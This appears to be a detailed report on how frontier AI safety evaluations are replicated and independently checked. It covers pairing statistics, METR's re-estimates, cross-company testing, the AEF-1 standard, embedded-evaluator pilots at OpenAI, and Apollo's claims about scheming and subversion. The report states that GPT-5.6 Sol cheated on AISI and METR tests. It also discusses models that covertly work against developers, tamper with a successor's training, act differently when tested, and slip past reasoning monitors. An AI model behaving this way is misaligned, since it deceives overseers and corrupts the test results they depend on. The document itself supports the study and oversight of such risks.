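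The teams can manage with far fewer if they use the same tasks and compare their results task by task, which is called pairing. Tasks that both runs pass or both fail say nothing about a difference. If b tasks pass only in the first run and c only in the second, the test statistic is

z = (c − b)/√(b + c)

Suppose again that the model always solves 24 tasks, always fails 136 and has an even chance on 40. Two identical runs will disagree on about 20 tasks. If only the developer's run passed four of these and only the evaluator's passed the other 16, the gap would again be 12 tasks, or 6 points. But z would be 12/√20 ≈ 2.7, and a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. At this rate of disagreement, about 215 shared tasks would give the same 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap as 740 separate tasks for each run.

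Pairing helps because a hard task is usually hard for both teams, so luck in the choice of tasks cancels out when their scores are compared. But if the 200 tasks happen to be unusually easy for this model, both scores will be too high, and pairing can't correct that.

Replication also helps less when a model's results vary from one attempt to the next. In a joint exercise that the Network published in July 2025, two open models each made ten attempts at 79 hacking tasks from a benchmark called Intercode. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model passed some attempts and failed others on 49% of the tasks, and the other did so on 57%. More attempts per task reduced the uncertainty, but the gain levelled off after about five.

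### METR's re-estimate of 14 models

METR has rechecked its own time horizon estimates after changing the test. It enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, updated 53 tasks and moved from Vivaria, its in-house software, to Inspect. METR re-estimated 14 models and found that the new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, inside its old interval of 68 to 281. One exception was a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old lower limit of 4.0.

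Staying within such wide intervals is an easy test, since GPT-5's estimate could have halved or doubled and still passed. METR adds that the intervals describe the spread for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas its two suites overlap heavily. Chance should therefore have moved the estimates by less than the intervals suggest. The changes also followed a pattern, in which older models' horizons fell and recent models' horizons rose. This shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

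To isolate the effect of the software, METR compared five models on the old tasks under both systems. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes under Inspect (39 to 150). These intervals overlap too much to reveal a difference, but a paired test across the tasks showed that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them.

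METR was checking its own work, so the comparison lacks the independence of an outside replication. Both sets of estimates presumably also went through the same statistical code, which would explain why the comparison did not expose the regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Each company was testing the other's safety claims by a new method rather than repeating a published score.

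OpenAI (2025) gave several models 60 forbidden requests in about 20 disguised versions each, and an automated grader rated how well they resisted. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When staff read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader often gave a bad mark to a model that redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it, and made this mistake more often with the Claude models.

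The exercise therefore exposed a weakness in OpenAI's grader as well as testing Claude. A company that tests only its own models may not notice how much its grader depends on the way those models refuse. The same problem limits comparison between companies, because OpenAI had developed almost all its scenarios for deceptive behaviour against its own smaller models, and they may not test Claude's weak points.

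The two companies agreed on some findings. VentureBeat reported that both found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. Because the companies are rivals and used different tests, their agreement is more convincing than either company's result alone.

A new method can also remove a flaw that a rerun would preserve. If a model recognises a developer's alignment test, it will probably recognise an exact copy too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably distinguish from transcripts of real use.

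### Reviewing instead of repeating

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, whose weights it planned to publish, to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate what a malicious user could achieve with it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this work. OpenAI therefore chose a review, in which outside assessors spent several weeks examining the methods, transcripts and results.

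The assessors' advice changed the final fine-tuning procedure, which a later rerun could not have done. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting others. But the assessors depended on OpenAI's own experiments. If its engineers had fine-tuned the model badly in a way the documents didn't show, the model would have looked safer than it was. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the test.

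Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which concluded that the misalignment risk was very low, together with an independent review by METR.

### Few replications so far

In 2026, no outside team seems to have published a rerun of a frontier developer's dangerous-capability test with both scores side by side. When government institutes test models jointly, they usually divide the work. In 2024, for example, the US and UK institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

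In July 2026 the two governments' institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Staff at two institutes may catch each other's mistakes before publication, but the assessment gives only one set of results, so readers can't see how far two separate runs would have differed.

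AISI and METR each found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in their own tests. This supports the general claim that the model cheats, but their tasks were different, so neither institute's cheating rate can confirm the other's.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI research, where people have little incentive to refute published results. It argues that safety results should stay provisional until other teams have tried to refute them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's framework does not explicitly commit to having outsiders replicate its evaluations unless the company's own advisory group asks for it.

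### What stands in the way

A team that wants to repeat a test often can't get the materials. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, found that developers almost never publish the protocols of their outside attack tests or the reasons for their thresholds. Outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims even for Claude Mythos Preview, which had a technical report, a risk report and independent evaluations. When the tasks are private, a second team has to write its own and loses the benefit of pairing, so in the invented example it would need 740 tasks instead of 215.

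The model may also disappear or change. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. Running more attempts reduces the effect of randomness but costs more money. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that reduces the cost by continuing a test where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is already precise.

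Evaluators with brief access before a release may also have time for only one run, since METR's full process takes at least one to two weeks. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared a week after the model's release, and the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

Contracts and terms of service can block a replication or its publication. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over an alleged breach of its terms, in the same month that the two companies published their results. OpenAI's contracts require outside assessors to get written approval before publishing work on unreleased models, which OpenAI describes as a check for confidentiality and accuracy. But if a company approved successful replications more readily than failed ones, the public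 record would look too favourable.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require researchers to share their materials publicly or with confidential reviewers. Researchers who could do neither would not be allowed to use their results to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. The rule would give researchers a reason to make their tests repeatable, but it would not cover the many safety claims that companies publish only in their own reports.

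### Shared tools and shared mistakes

Two evaluators may agree because both made the same mistake. Suppose evaluator i obtains the score

sᵢ = θ + B + εᵢ

where θ is the model's true success rate, B is an error in a harness or grader that everyone uses, and εᵢ is chance. Averaging the scores of k evaluators divides the typical chance error by √k but leaves B unchanged. More replications therefore help no more than extra tasks do. With the faulty time limit, the combined score of ten evaluators with 200 fresh tasks each would fall below 20% about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one evaluator.

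In the 2025 joint exercise, some tasks had faults that would have affected any institute using the same test environment. One Intercode task referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed every attempt at another task, apparently because the test environment could not reach a file on the internet. Signs of such problems appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, though some of those attempts would have failed anyway.

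A shared grader can mislead several evaluators in the same way. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two language models used as graders disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages. Two evaluators who used the same one of these graders could agree perfectly and both overrate an agent's safety.

Mistakes also spread when people copy conclusions without checking them. The detailed analysis in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* shows that raising the temperature, the setting for randomness, hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F. The paper's list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error.

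The case for a common harness is that it makes scores comparable. If the three institutes in the 2024 pilot had each tested a different model, differences in their code could have made one model look 5 points worse than another. More people also read and fix shared code. But a common harness can still favour some models, as METR found when o3 and GPT-4o did better under Vivaria.

Evaluators could use a common harness to compare models, but have one team rebuild the harness and grader when a release depends on the score. Both versions should run on the same tasks. In the invented test, the model would pass only about four more tasks overall with a second harness that had no time limit, too few for even a paired statistical test to detect reliably. But it would pass about 13 tasks that it had failed with the first harness. A reviewer could read those 13 failed transcripts instead of all 160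 or so, and would probably find three or four that ended at the 60-minute limit.

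## What conditions do third-party evaluators set for trustworthy findings?

An outside team can rebuild a harness or read transcripts of failed runs only if the developer hands over the materials, and readers benefit only if the team may publish what it finds. Several evaluators have therefore written down the terms they want, which cover their independence from the developer and what they get to see.

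### AEF-1, requirement by requirement

Transluce, the maker of Docent, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. The Forum's main standard is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, dated December 4, 2025 on Transluce's *Governance* page. It includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, groups the requirements under five headings and describes how it meets each one.

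Evaluators need sufficient access and resources. SecureBio asks for snapshots as close as possible to the version the developer will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests snapshots without safety filters or, as AISI does, without safety training. In the invented hacking test, refusing 15% of the tasks at random would lower the model's score from 22% to 18.7% on average (0.85 × 22%), which is below the threshold. SecureBio can't force a developer to supply either kind of snapshot, but if it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report.

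AEF-1 prohibits the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to disclose other potential conflicts of interest. One checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses recent jobs and pending offers. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

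SecureBio also keeps control of the analysis by choosing its own methods, interpreting the evidence and writing its own reports. Developers see a report before publication so they can point out confidential business information. In the invented test, the developer could ask the evaluator to remove a trade secret, but not to leave out the attempts that ended at the time limit.

The evaluator's report has to describe methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them. SecureBio lists the tests, tools and settings it used, the scores, and which versions of the model it had and for how long. If any of this was inadequate, SecureBio explains how that probably affected its judgement of the risk. ISED says in its own guidance that readers need such detail to judge whether a test measures what the evaluator says it does and whether its conditions resemble real use.

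AEF-1's last heading covers sensitive information. SecureBio withholds material that would be dangerous to publish or that is protected intellectual property, and states whether the gaps materially affect its conclusions. Developers may not redact a result for being unfavourable. For example, the invented model's developer could have the evaluator remove a working attack from the report, but not the 22% score.

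If SecureBio's results are suitable for publication, it publishes a separate report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It may also change or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its tests are too weak.

### What METR discloses

METR adopted AEF-1 early, using the checklist in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Its later work on Anthropic shows how much the disclosed terms can matter to a reader. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on far more evidence.

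| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Extensive non-public data, including a private version of the Risk Report |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Effect on the published text | Minor changes after feedback, none to the conclusions | Conclusions about risk published freely, much of the support for them missing |

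For the November assessment, METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. It also disclosed that one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, which the question does not cover. A completed checklist is therefore most useful when the evaluator adds relevant facts that the checklist does not require.

The two documents have opposite weaknesses. Readers of the October review could see METR's whole argument, but METR had only Anthropic's account to work from, so it could not have found a faulty log or a missing run. By November METR had greater access, which made its judgement better informed, but it could not show much of what it had seen, so the judgement was harder for anyone else to check.

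METR set out its approach to risk assessment on October 14. Under its transparency terms, a developer may redact confidential material, but METR may disclose that the developer has done so and whether any finding depends significantly on what is missing. In November, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR acknowledges the limits of this arrangement. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but readers can't form an independent view of the best evidence when it is ambiguous and secret.

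Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, had warned about such reliance on expert judgement a few weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. With METR's disclosures, readers can at least see how opaque a judgement is.

### Why test before the final version?

Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company before then, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. A model may also behave differently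 when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

Apollo Research proposes training-run assessments as part of the remedy. An evaluator would examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This could expose problems that don't show up in a final score. For example, an evaluator who could read Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data would have known to discount its low blackmail rate.

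Testing earlier versions of a model can supplement testing of the final version but can't replace it. If an intermediate snapshot solved 17% of the tasks and the released model solved 22%, only the 22% figure would bear on whether the released model needs extra safeguards.

### The open letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators. The Forum responded on September 18 with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it at publication, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the number has since passed 200. They argue that embedded evaluations are credible only if they are objective, transparent, independent and safe from company interference, and they set five minimum conditions:

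| Condition | What companies should do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Use evaluators they don't own or govern and have no other significant business with; never make payment depend on findings | The evaluator could profit from a favourable result |
| Range of expertise | Embed several organisations and let them report disagreements | One team may lack the knowledge to judge every risk |
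| Transparency | Limit non-disclosure agreements, allow publication and give evaluators direct contact with the board | Managers could filter or delay bad news |
| Protection from retaliation | Accept reasonable methods and unflattering conclusions without punishing the evaluator, whose funding should continue | Fear of a lawsuit or lost income could soften a report |
| Access | Give evaluators the same systems, data and tools as senior staff who do similar work, and let them speak to staff alone | The company could choose what the evaluator sees |

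The transparency condition is stricter than the terms METR had in November, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. The signatories would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety. They would also put a time limit on the process, which stops a company from holding back a report until after the release.

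Anthropic published its own criteria for evaluators in October, and they overlap with the letter's. It wants evaluators to be experts in how evaluations go wrong, to hold no equity in the company they assess, and not to depend on it. The letter also calls for protecting evaluators after they reach a conclusion unwelcome to the company.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* fills in some of the many practical details that the letter leaves open. It recommends that assessments start with how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that they have a clear route for escalating serious concerns. In November, OpenAI agreed to smaller pilots, including a four-month pilot for six Apollo staff,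 according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and a six-week pilot for a team described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### Claims that an evaluator can try to disprove

Even with full access, an evaluator needs to know what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or falsify them. The principles are designed for one danger, scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer didn't intend. Apollo borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries and calls its principles a minimal starting point.

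Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
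3. The model never attempted subversion while staff were using it inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

An evaluator would need the training tasks and reward signals to check the first claim, test transcripts for the second, and logs of internal use for the third. For the fourth, the evaluator could plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the company's monitors catch.

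The claims differ in how easily an evaluator can disprove or confirm them. A single confirmed attempt is enough to refute the claim that subversion never happened inside the company, but a search that finds nothing may show very little. Suppose one in 100,000 internal transcripts contains an attempt. An evaluator who checks n random transcripts, and recognises an attempt on sight, finds at least one with probability

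1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

With 10,000 transcripts this is about 10%, and it takes about 300,000 to reach 95%. The evaluator would need a language model to read most of them, and that model will miss attempts if the reasoning in the transcripts no longer reveals them. The evidence for the second and third claims therefore depends partly on the fourth.

Cotra doubts that the field is ready for this kind of verification. Companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone can cleanly verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on the tests.

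Apollo's design addresses the first of these objections better than the second. A developer that adopts it has to make specific claims, and everyone can see which ones it declines to make. But the word "strong" in the claim about evaluations has no agreed meaning, so the developer and evaluator could examine the same tests and disagree about whether the tests support the claim. They should agree beforehand on which tests count and which results would refute the claim, as in a preregistered evaluation.

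### Two scales for comparing assessments

The term "independent assessment" may refer to a two-day review or to a year of embedded work. Two proposals from January 2026 would let readers tell the two apart.

Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rate how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the better outside tests that companies already allow. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the developer's unverified claims. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors, which might make it strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers now and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for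 the most advanced of them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible because they require methods that auditors don't have.

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises the eight principles behind the proposal, which include independence, rigour and continuous monitoring. Under these principles, auditors examine the company as well as its models. They consider misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, the theft of private data or model weights, and social effects such as users' emotional dependence on AI. An audit with this scope would have included the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters were off.

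The other scale rates access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and the time available, and propose three levels that they match to the standards in the Code:

| Access level | The model | Information |
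|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the replies | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators get part of what lies behind the replies | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators can examine the weights and internal activity | Comprehensive |

For the invented hacking test, AL1 would let an evaluator run its own 200 tasks, but a low score could result from refusals the evaluator couldn't switch off. An evaluator with AL3 could retrain the model to stop refusing, or look for internal signs that the model recognised the test. Time matters at every level, and an evaluator with the full weights for three days might learn less than one with ordinary access for a month.

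An assessment can score high on one scale and low on the other. For example, an evaluator with a model's weights has AL3 access, but its findings give little assurance about the product if the evaluator can't confirm that the developer will release those same weights.

### Which failures would these conditions catch?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title. Even if a company truthfully announced that outsiders had worked in its offices for months, the public would not know whether they had checked anything important.

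A simple calculation shows what the evaluator's work has to add. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that the developer hid a run of the invented test. Let a be the chance that the evaluator finds a hidden run if one exists, and r the chance that it then reports what it found. If the evaluator never raises a false alarm, a clean report reduces the probability of a hidden run to

0.2(1 − ar) / (1 − 0.2ar)

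| Evaluator | a | r | Chance of a hidden run after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, but sees little | 0.1 | 1 | 18% |
| Sees a lot, but fears losing its contract | 0.9 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Independent and sees a lot | 0.9 | 1 | 2% |

Rules on ownership, payment and retaliation increase r but not a. Brookings' title is right in the sense that access makes a higher a possible but doesn't guarantee it. An evaluator that never searches the company's records for other runs will find few of them, no matter which records it has permission to open.

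The proposals do unequally well against the faults that can change a score:

| Proposal | Grader bug | Undisclosed run | Swapped snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1's conflict and redaction rules | Don't find it, but help the finding reach readers | Same | Same |
| AEF-1's access and methods rules | Help if the evaluator uses its own grader | Little help | Identify the version tested, but not the one released |
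| Access on the open letter's terms | Could expose it, if evaluators read the code and transcripts | Could expose it, if they search computing records | Could expose it, if they compare hashes before and after release |
| Apollo's four claims | Only if the bug affects evidence about scheming | Same | Only if the evaluator checks which version each claim covers |

An honest evaluator can follow every AEF-1 requirement and still publish a wrong number. METR made its regularisation mistake without any developer influencing the analysis. Disclosing methods gives others a chance to find such a mistake, though METR's was visible only in the code.

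Undisclosed runs are even harder to detect, because an evaluator following AEF-1 reports fully on its own tests, which may be a small part of what the developer ran. An evaluator with a senior employee's access could compare the runs in the developer's report with the jobs on the developer's servers. The open letter would entitle evaluators to look but doesn't require them to make this comparison. Evaluators could easily add it to their terms, along with rerunning the grader on saved outputs and recording the hash of each snapshot. Their reports could then list which of these checks they carried out and which records the company refused to show.

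Hashes recorded during an assessment can't rule out that the developer swaps the model later. If a six-week assessment ends before release and the developer changes the model in week seven, the evaluator's report describes a different model from the one released. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, under which the same team would still be there to compare the hashes on release day.

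## How independent are third-party evaluators in practice?

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced its first agreements for embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The agreements test how much a developer will concede on access and publication when it writes most of the rules.

### What the four agreements cover

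The pilots described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms for each evaluator:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training snapshots and data, evaluation results, monitoring records, some researchers |
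| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Snapshots from that run, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many old transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs, with a view to monitoring and debugging them | The models' internal activity |

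(In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.)

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, the details of which are not yet settled. METR can set its own priorities within a single training run, and also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to assess the company's monitors.

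Transluce's pilot comes closest to checking evaluation results, because its staff will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. None of the four evaluators is responsible for checking a dangerous-capability score like the 22% in the hypothetical hacking test.

Goodfire's findings, unlike those of the other three, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but readers will learn less from it than from the other three about whether OpenAI's published claims are true.

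### Can OpenAI veto a finding?

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training rewarded and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will list questions Apollo couldn't assess.

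Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the text in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also gets the complete, unredacted findings, so managers can't filter what the board sees. However, every step of the appeal stays within OpenAI and its parent foundation.

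OpenAI does have something like a veto over results about its internal models. Transluce gets access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids it to publish any results about such models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests catch deception in the released models but miss it in the internal one, the public report would contain only the finding about the released models. The lack of results about internal models in the report is therefore not evidence that the findings were good or bad. The restriction matters because developers use their strongest models internally first.

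Earlier terms were more restrictive in one respect. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. This gave OpenAI more power than a right to redact, because it could have blocked the whole post. METR still reported the model's extensive cheating and disclosed the approval requirement at the top of the post, but outsiders can't tell whether the requirement changed the wording.

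OpenAI also wants time to act on what evaluators find. Constantin reported on September 22 that its principles for outside assessors included time to fix findings before publication, and the November protocols have a section on "responsible disclosure periods". Such delays make sense because a report that describes a gap in a company's monitoring could help someone exploit it. But the fix, or the wait for one, could last until after a release decision. A company may also fix the problem and then point out that the report describes an old system. Evaluators can limit this by stating the date they reported the problem and describing the system as it was that day.

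### The September pledges

The November terms are narrower than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic was the first to pledge embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman made his pledge after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field, and that he spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems. At the end of September, Apollo Research argued that outside testing isn't meaningful without access equivalent to an employee's.

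Transluce says its access is not comparable to that standard. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow in scope and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. This matters because staff are likely to mention things in chat that never make it into a report. If the developer in the invented example had run its test three times and published one score, the run manifest might list a single run even though the team had discussed the other two in its messages. The model that criticised Anthropic's draft Risk Report in August had access to such messages.

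OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Mowshowitz accepts that the pilots are a real, voluntary step with credible partners. But he notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company may be backing away from the pledge.

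Anthropic's arrangement with METR has had a different weakness. METR saw far more for its November assessment than it could publish. Employees can't publish company secrets either, so employee-like access helps the public only when it comes with a right to publish.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed to. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". It also reports the response of Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who said the statement mischaracterised the initial access that OpenAI had intended to give, and that the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing.

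OpenAI's announcement supports Apollo on one point. OpenAI promised access to selected "models and training checkpoints", in the plural, along with records of monitoring and flagged behaviour. But it described this as access for the first of two stages, and Chen's reference to "initial access" leaves room for more later. The talks were still under way on December 5, so the final scope may be wider than the one Meinke described.

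If the narrow reading held, Apollo could say very little about the four claims it was assigned to assess. Finding a reward for subversion in a single stage of one model's training would refute the claim that training did not reward subversion, but finding none there would not confirm it. Checking the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use requires records of that use, which are not part of training. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the assigned claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

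The public at least knows about the problem. Apollo Research had treated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential to the deal. Without such a right, readers could mistake a narrow assessment that found no problems for a broad one.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

A company's employees can point evaluators to what its documents leave out. Von Arx said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Under the pilot's rules, OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to add people to the list. By Von Arx's reading, only two of the four organisations may talk to employees.

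Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. There is a case for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken and publishing a rumour in an official report would be unfair to the company, but it makes the evaluator dependent on records. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team ran the hacking test three times. An evaluator with access to the server logs can look for the other two runs and report them, but without the logs it has to ask the company to confirm something embarrassing.

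These limits could reduce the chance that an evaluator learns about the hidden runs. Suppose five employees know about the runs, and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning them to an evaluator. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If only two of the five are on the approved list, the chance falls to 36%. If those two are also nervous and the probability for each drops to 10%, the chance is 19%.

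On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

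Outsiders can't tell who is right because neither the messages nor the investigation is public. The effect on what other employees tell evaluators may be similar either way. Even if the three did break a legitimate rule, colleagues who are unsure exactly what it allows will probably tell METR less than they could. A list of approved employees could help, since the people on it know they may talk. But it makes things worse for everyone else, and the person who noticed a fault may not be on it. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the pilots' conditions unacceptable.

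### Why an evaluator might soften a report

Even an honest evaluator can be under pressure from the developer, which must give permission to test an unreleased model, may pay for the work, and decides whether to invite the evaluator back. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding therefore risks losing its next assessment, along with the staff and reputation that depend on access. Government institutes also depend on developers for access, as Transformer pointed out in the case of AISI and GPT-5.5.

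Suppose that an unfavourable report lowers the probability of another invitation by d, and that the invitation is worth V to the evaluator. Softening the report would save it d × V on average. But if others discover the softening with probability q, the evaluator loses some amount R of its reputation. It has an incentive to soften the report when

d × V > q × R

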